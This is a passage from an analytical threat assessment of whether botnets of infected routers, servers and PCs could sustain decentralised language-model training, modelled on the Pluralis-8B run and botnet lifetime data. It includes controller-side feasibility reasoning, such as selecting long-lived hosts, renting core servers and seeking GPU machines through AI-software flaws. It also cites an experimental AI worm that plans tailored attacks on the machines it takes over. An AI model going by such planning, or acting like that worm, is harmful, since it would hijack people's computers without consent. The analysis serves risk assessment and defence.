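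Volunteer computing has much longer records of ordinary PCs. SETI@home, a search for signs of alien life in radio signals, ran on BOINC, which lets people lend their computers to scientific projects. In *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, Anderson and Fedak analysed about 330,000 computers that were taking part in February 2006. The average computer stayed for 91 days from its first contact to its last. This is an underestimate because they measured only computers that had been silent for at least a month, which left out those still taking part.

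Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010), in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*, had a much larger sample of 2.7 million SETI@home computers from January 2006 to September 2010. They found that the fraction still taking part after t days was close to

e^(−(t/135)^0.58)

Because the exponent is less than 1, a computer becomes less likely to leave the longer it has stayed. An exponent of 1 would give every computer the same chance of leaving each day. The formula gives a median stay of 72 days and a mean of 213 days. As a check, 2.7 million computers over 1,704 days is about 1,580 new ones a day. Multiplying that by the mean stay gives about 337,000 active at once, which is within the 300,000 to 350,000 that Heien and colleagues counted.

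| Further time | New volunteers still taking part | Volunteers of 90 days' standing still taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 84% | 97% |
| 40 days | 61% | 83% |
| 90 days | 45% | 68% |

An organiser who chose only computers that had already stayed for three months would therefore lose far fewer during a 40-day run. However, computers with faster processors and more memory, which training needs most, tended to leave sooner. Heien and colleagues couldn't explain why.

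Even computers that stayed for months weren't always available. Anderson and Fedak found that BOINC was running 81% of the time on average. While it was running, the computer had a network connection 83% of the time, and the owner's settings allowed BOINC to work 84% of the time. If these conditions were independent, all three held 56% of the time. The figure would probably be higher today because connections are more reliable than in 2006, when some volunteers still used dial-up modems.

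These percentages don't show how long each session lasts. A PC that is off for four and a half hours every night and one that is off for ten weeks every summer are both on about 81% of the time. The first would have to rejoin a training run every day, and the second only once a year.

Interruptions matter little to most volunteer computing projects because each computer works on its own task. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars, gives each computer two weeks to return a result, according to *Einstein@Home Discovery of 24 Pulsars in the Parkes Multi-beam Pulsar Survey* (2013). A PC can be off every night, or for a whole week, and still finish on time. Because they can't trust every volunteer, many projects give the same task to two computers and compare the answers, which roughly halves their useful computing power.

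The stays of months in SETI@home and three days in Pluralis-8B are hard to compare directly. The SETI@home figures cover the whole time from first contact to last, including any gaps, while the Pluralis-8B figure counts each return as a new stay. Pluralis-8B was also open for only 34 days, so no stay could be longer. Taking part in SETI@home was much less demanding, too. It used about 32 megabytes of memory and mostly ran when the processor was otherwise idle, whereas Pluralis-8B required an expensive GPU and removed machines that couldn't keep up.

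## Do measured botnet lifetimes fit a run of several weeks?

Many measured botnet lifetimes fit a run of several weeks. Infected routers, cameras and servers have often stayed in botnets for longer than the volunteers' machines stayed in Pluralis-8B, which trained successfully for 40 days. But the devices with the longest measured stays can't train a language model, many PCs would switch off before they finished joining, and thousands of hosts can disappear together at night or in a takedown.

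### How much of a host's time is useful

A worker's time counts only after it has finished joining. Suppose that joining takes J and that stays are exponential with mean L, so a host has the same chance of leaving in every hour, however long it has already stayed. A fraction e^(−J/L) of hosts then last long enough to finish joining. Those hosts still have L left on average, because the time they have already spent makes no difference. The useful share of all host time is therefore

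e^(−J/L) × L / L = e^(−J/L)

Computers took about 6.9 hours to join the Pluralis-8B training run. If stays are exponentially distributed, Hajime's median stay of 5 hours implies a mean of 5 / ln 2 = 7.2 hours. With the same joining time, the useful share of Hajime bots' total time would be 38%. The share is 92% for Pluralis-8B's own contributors, who stayed 3.4 days on average, and 98% for Raptor Train's 17 days.

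The table also includes the two download times calculated earlier for an 8-billion-weight model on a 100-megabit connection: 21 minutes for the weights alone and 2 hours 8 minutes with the running averages. The last two rows assume that every session has the same length, S, so the useful share is (S − J)/S.

| Host and length of stay | J = 21 minutes | J = 2 hours 8 minutes | J = 6.9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
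| Hajime, median 5 hours | 95% | 74% | 38% |
| Mirai on routers, mean 12 hours | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| Mozi, mean 48.8 hours | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| Pluralis-8B contributors, mean 3.4 days | Over 99% | 97% | 92% |
| Raptor Train, mean 17 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |
| SystemBC servers, mean 38 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |
| Office PC, on for 8.5 hours | 96% | 75% | 19% |
| Home PC, on for 4 hours | 91% | 47% | 0% |

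A PC that is on for four hours a day never finishes joining, even if it stays infected for years.

The calculation assumes that a host must repeat the whole joining process after every interruption. This matters for Raptor Train because its 17-day lifetime may include restarts. If a router restarted about once a day and was infected again each time, its mean unbroken stay would be 24 hours and its useful share would be 75%.

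The formula also treats J as fixed, but Pluralis-8B's joining time was 500 training steps, and steps take longer when fewer hosts are doing useful work. If J₀ is the joining time when every host is useful, the useful share u of a botnet of fixed size has to satisfy

u = e^(−J₀/(uL))

This equation has a solution only if L is at least e × J₀ (about 2.72 × J₀), or about 19 hours when J₀ is 6.9 hours. If stays are shorter, slow steps lengthen the joining time, so fewer hosts finish joining, which slows the steps further until the run almost stops. Hajime and Mirai would both fall below that limit if their stays were exponentially distributed. For stays of 3.4 days, the correction lowers the useful share only from 92% to 91%. Pluralis-8B could not have stalled this way, because the company's own machines would have kept training whatever the contributors did.

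### What a long tail changes

Real stays have a longer tail than the exponential formula assumes. In the ten days when Hajime's median was 5.6 hours, an exponential distribution would have left 5% of hosts still infected after a day, but Herwig and colleagues found 18.3%. A curve of the kind that described SETI@home's volunteers fits both figures:

e^(−(t/10.2)^0.62)

where t is in hours. Its mean is 14.8 hours, and with a joining time of 6.9 hours the useful share is 71%, compared with 43% for an exponential distribution with the same median. The long-lasting hosts do most of the work, though. Only 45% of newly infected hosts stay long enough to finish joining, so more than half would download the model and contribute nothing.

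For a given mean, more variation in the length of stays can raise the useful share but never lower it. The share is lowest, at 1 − J/L, when every host stays for exactly the mean time. For a mean of 17 days, this minimum is also 98%, so the shape of the distribution hardly affects the result for Raptor Train, though it makes a large difference for means of a few hours.

### Departures between two averaging rounds

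Workers also have to take part in averaging, or their copies of the model drift apart. Pluralis-8B averaged part of the weights every 20 steps, about every 16 minutes. With Hajime's exponential mean of 7.2 hours, the fraction of hosts that leave in such an interval is

1 − e^(−0.27/7.2) = 3.7%

A direct count gives an even lower figure. Hajime gained about 84,000 new keys a day but stayed at about 40,000 hosts, so about 960 hosts, or 2.4%, left every 16 minutes.

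Training suffered in *Agora*'s tests when fewer than about 85% of workers completed the averaging. For independent departures to remove 15% of the workers between two rounds, the mean stay would have to be under 1.7 hours. A small group would sometimes lose more than that share by chance. In a stage of 16 workers that stayed as long as Hajime's bots, three or more would leave in about one interval in 50. But one incomplete round did little damage, and training suffered only when failures were repeated. In another test, the researchers cut off up to five contributors in one stage while they were sending their weights, which hardly affected the averaging among the remaining workers.

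Joining time therefore limits training much more than averaging does. If stays were exponentially distributed and as short as Hajime's, a fleet would waste 62% of its host time on joining but lose less than 4% of its workers between averaging rounds.

### Infected hosts compared with volunteers

Raptor Train's devices stayed five times as long as Pluralis-8B's volunteers, and SystemBC's servers stayed 11 times as long. Judged only by length of stay, both would have been better workers than the volunteers, but the comparison looks very different once it includes the machines themselves.

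| | Pluralis-8B contributors | Infected hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stay | 3.4 days | From about half a day to 38 days |
| GPU | At least 24 GB of memory | None that could train in routers and cameras; no count for servers |
| Ordinary memory | At least 80 GB | About 256 MB in a home router, 16 GB in a small server |
| Download speed | At least 200 megabits per second | Not measured; many home connections are slower |
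| Open to connections from outside | Required | About 20% of Torpig's PCs |
| Owner | Chose to take part | Would probably remove the software |
| Machines always available | 44, run by the company | Command servers, which do no training |

#### The wrong machines

The good measurements of long stays in a botnet come from routers, cameras and cheap servers. They are weak evidence of how long machines with GPUs would stay, because those machines have different kinds of owners and would be running at full load.

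However, some infected machines could train a model, such as the Ray cluster with A100s, and criminals may come to value such machines more. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that runs language models on the computers it takes over, which gives an attacker a reason to look for good hardware. Training a model would need more memory than running one, but a botnet built to run models would still contain better machines than Mirai did. If those machines stayed infected as long as SystemBC's servers, they would be available long enough for a short training run. Nobody has published measurements that could confirm or rule this out.

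A controller might also use only hosts that had already lasted a long time. Under the curve fitted to Hajime, about 37% of the hosts live at any moment would have been infected for more than a day. They would stay for another 37 hours on average, compared with 28 hours for all live hosts, which is a modest gain and still far short of several weeks. The controller would also have to do without nearly two thirds of the botnet. Selection works better where lifetimes have a longer tail, as they did among SETI@home's volunteers. But SETI@home's faster computers with more memory tended to leave sooner, so selecting for long stays could leave a controller with worse hardware.

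#### Slow connections

Home connections usually send data much more slowly than they receive it, and Pluralis-8B's workers had to send a lot. For each small batch, a worker in a middle stage sent about 13 megabits, half in the forward pass and half in the backward pass. The average contributor processed about 80 small batches a minute, so it uploaded about 18 megabits per second. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would have only 2 megabits per second left for averaging. Each worker had to send about 1,450 megabits for averaging within 150 seconds, which would take about 12 minutes at that speed.

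This objection is weaker than it seems. If the worker stopped processing batches during the averaging, it could send everything in 73 seconds and lose only about 7% of its working time. *Agora*'s tests also suggest that the company's minimum connection speed was cautious. At 50 and 100 megabits per second, more averaging rounds were incomplete, but nearly all the data still arrived. Those tests used simulated connections without the sudden slowdowns of real ones, so they probably overstate how well slow connections work. Still, a slow connection would mostly reduce the amount of work a host did.

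A lack of memory is harder to overcome. Pluralis-8B kept the precise weights and the optimizer's running averages in ordinary memory, which is one reason it required 80 gigabytes. Dividing a model into more stages reduces the memory each machine needs, but each batch then has to cross the internet more times. *Agora* found that machines did less work when delays were long.

#### No stable core

Pluralis-8B depended on the company's 44 machines for its first and last stages, its averaging and its checkpoints. *Agora* acknowledges that the run was not decentralised in this respect. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although several companies were aiming for it. A botnet made up only of infected hosts would have no equivalent of the company's 44 machines.

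A controller could rent the core machines for a training run. Black Lotus Labs found that Raptor Train's rented servers lasted about 77 days on average, longer than Pluralis-8B's whole run. But those servers only had to pass on orders and files, while Pluralis-8B's core needed good GPUs and probably supplied 56% of the run's computing power.

Renting that much hardware would remove most of the reason for having a botnet. The company's machines had a combined peak of about 22,000 teraFLOPS. If they had been in one place and as efficient as the H100 cluster on the run's dashboard, they would have processed

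22,000 × 6.74 = 148,000 tokens per second

The entire run, including all contributors, processed about 170,000. The company could therefore have trained the model almost as fast without volunteers. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all the company's machines had the same GPU, but the GPUs would have to differ greatly to change the conclusion. A controller who could afford the core would gain little from the infected hosts.

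A smaller core might be enough. When the researchers removed four of the 12 workers that did the averaging in the middle of a round, that round was incomplete, but the following ones were normal. This suggests that less reliable machines could do the averaging if others could take over. Somebody would still have to store checkpoints, supply text and keep the first and last stages running.

A botnet also includes machines run by people who want the training to fail. To study botnets, researchers often join them with decoy machines. In a training botnet, a decoy could return wrong results and damage the model. Pluralis-8B checked that contributors were running unmodified software, and Covenant-72B's validator tested each participant's changes before using them. A botnet would need a similar check, and the machine running it would be another target for defenders.

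### When hosts leave together

With 10,000 workers and a mean stay of 17 days, only about seven workers leave in a typical 16-minute interval. Participation would fall below 85% if 1,500 workers left in one interval, but independent departures would practically never cause this, so a loss that large must have a common cause.

#### Nights

The most regular common cause is people switching off their PCs. Take the earlier example of 10,000 infected PCs in each of three regions, with 6,000 live at any moment. Suppose that 1,000 PCs in each region never switch off and another 3,000 are on only during the eight working hours. Each of those 3,000 spends 6.9 hours joining and has 1.1 hours left. The average number of live hosts doing useful work is then

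3,000 + 3,000 × 1.1/8 = 3,400

The 3,000 PCs that are always on do 88% of the useful work, and the 9,000 that are switched off at night do the rest.

So many PCs arriving together also causes problems. Pluralis-8B admitted contributors gradually because each arrival changed the shared directory that workers used to find one another. Directory lookups still took nine to ten times as long after the run opened to the public. The run's busiest day had 107 arrivals, while the botnet in the example would have 3,000 every eight hours.

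#### Software updates

Installing an update often restarts a computer, which interrupts its work and can end the infection. Companies tend to install updates during planned maintenance periods, so many of their machines can restart on the same night.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives an idea of how quickly this happens. Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, analysed more than a billion records of flaws that attackers were known to be using. In 2025, 35% of the affected installations were still unfixed 28 days after the US government had listed the flaw. A constant rate of fixing that leaves 35% after 28 days has a mean of 27 days. If every fix also removed the malware, and other losses gave hosts a mean stay of 17 days, the combined mean would be

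1 / (1/17 + 1/27) = 10.4 days

The useful share would fall only from 98% to 97%, so updates spread over a month are a minor problem for a training run. They matter more if many machines restart together, or if the updates close the flaw that a controller needs to infect replacements.

#### Takedowns

In November 2026, Google disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). The back door was in the firmware (the permanent software on a device) of TV boxes, and Google linked it to their manufacturer. A restart wouldn't remove it, so these devices could have stayed available for years, but one operation could affect all of them. TV boxes are also poorly suited to training.

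The chance of a takedown during a run depends on how long botnets usually operate before one. If a botnet has the same chance of being taken down every day and lasts a mean of M days, the chance during a run of T days is

1 − e^(−T/M)

| Mean time before a takedown | Botnet that lasted about this long | Chance in 33 days | Chance in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Kimwolf | 20% | 45% |
| 18 months | Aisuru | 6% | 15% |
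| 4 years | Raptor Train | 2% | 6% |

The percentages are only illustrations, because each row bases its mean on a single botnet. Those botnets had also already become large, and a new one running expensive GPUs at full load might attract attention much sooner. But Raptor Train operated for more than four years, so a takedown might not come in time to stop a run of a few weeks.

Failures with a common cause can do more damage if they affect one part of the model. Around step 38,000 of the Pluralis-8B run, one stage lost a lot of its computing power. The other stages still had enough machines, but the whole run slowed down because every batch has to pass through every stage.

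### Do AI-found flaws make botnets easier to keep?

AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers, which could help attackers infect machines, help defenders protect them, or both. As noted earlier, a botnet that gains A hosts a day and keeps each for an average of L days settles at A × L hosts. A new flaw that attackers can use raises A. It doesn't raise L, which depends on how soon owners restart, clean or replace their devices. It can lower L if rival criminals use the same flaw to take over the hosts.

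#### Infection

Hajime is a clear example from 2018, before AI played any part. Herwig and colleagues counted an average of 42,674 live hosts in the last hour of 24 March, the day Hajime began using a flaw in MikroTik routers. By the start of 26 March, the count was 93,467. On 8 May, Hajime added two flaws that researchers had published only ten days earlier, and the botnet peaked at 95,746 hosts 31 hours later. By 31 May, the average had fallen back to 42,042.

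The second surge therefore disappeared within about three weeks, less than the 33 days it took to train Trinity Large. Exploiting new flaws can double a botnet's size in a day or two, but the added hosts may not stay. A controller with a steady supply of new flaws might maintain the botnet's size, but the hosts would keep changing.

In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws published rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number newly exploited rose by 10%, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, which Garrity (2026) wrote for the security company VulnCheck. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is close to the 1.4% ratio for flaws in general. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws with AI, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had become published flaws, and attackers had exploited one.

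The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Attackers may be working faster, but part of the fall could come from a large increase in new flaws. When more of the flaws available to attackers are recent, the median falls even if nobody works faster. Attackers began using about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. It is also too early to judge the newest flaws, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw years after its publication.

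AI can also speed up the attacks themselves. In an AI-assisted break-in at an internet provider, the attackers installed hidden access on three servers within 13 minutes, according to Microsoft (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). The worm that Guan and colleagues tested creates a separate plan of attack for each machine, so fixing one flaw doesn't stop it. Even without this kind of worm, the router botnet JDY already scans for newly published flaws within hours (Constantin, *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, 2026).

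New flaws may make little difference for routers and cameras, because attackers who can still get into devices through old flaws have less need for new ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* that attackers were still trying to use a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers.

Flaws in AI software matter more here because the machines that run it are more likely to have GPUs. Garrity counts 28 flaws in AI products that attackers are known to have used, and VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks that used ten of them. In attacks on LangFlow, a program for building AI applications, intruders stole passwords and installed mining software. It is unknown how many machines they took over or how long they kept them.

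#### Cleanup

More discoveries also mean more fixes to install, and organisations were already falling behind in 2025. The number of affected installations in Qualys's records grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi found that organisations fixed more of them than ever, but the share left unfixed grew. CyberScoop reports a similar result from Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations.

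| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known use by attackers | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Exploited flaws in use by the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Affected installations still unfixed after 28 days | 27% (2024) | 35% (2025) | Abbasi |
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) | CyberScoop |
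| Critical flaws on the US government's list that organisations fixed fully | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) | CyberScoop |

Abbasi also gives a much shorter median of nine days from detecting a flaw to fixing it, and this median hadn't changed. The two medians probably differ because an organisation hasn't fully fixed a flaw until it has dealt with every affected machine. Qualys sells software for this work, so it has an interest in describing the problem as urgent, but Verizon's figures support the same conclusion.

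The 2025 data mostly predate the surge in AI-found flaws, so they can't show its effect. The people who install fixes already had little spare capacity when the surge began, according to the same data. AI could reduce their workload by testing and installing fixes automatically, as Abbasi recommends, but the figures don't yet show this happening.

Fixing a flaw keeps attackers from using it again, but malware already on the machine can stay there, as Conficker did for years after Microsoft's update. Slower fixes therefore make it easier for a controller to find new hosts and regain old ones, but it is unclear whether they make infections last longer. None of the 2026 figures measures whether AI has made owners quicker to notice and remove malware.

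On balance, the evidence suggests that AI is more likely to speed up infection than to keep hosts in a botnet longer. Faster infection would help a controller replace lost hosts, but each replacement would still have to join the run. If hosts stayed only as long as Hajime's did and joining took 6.9 hours, more than half of the new hosts would leave before doing any useful work.
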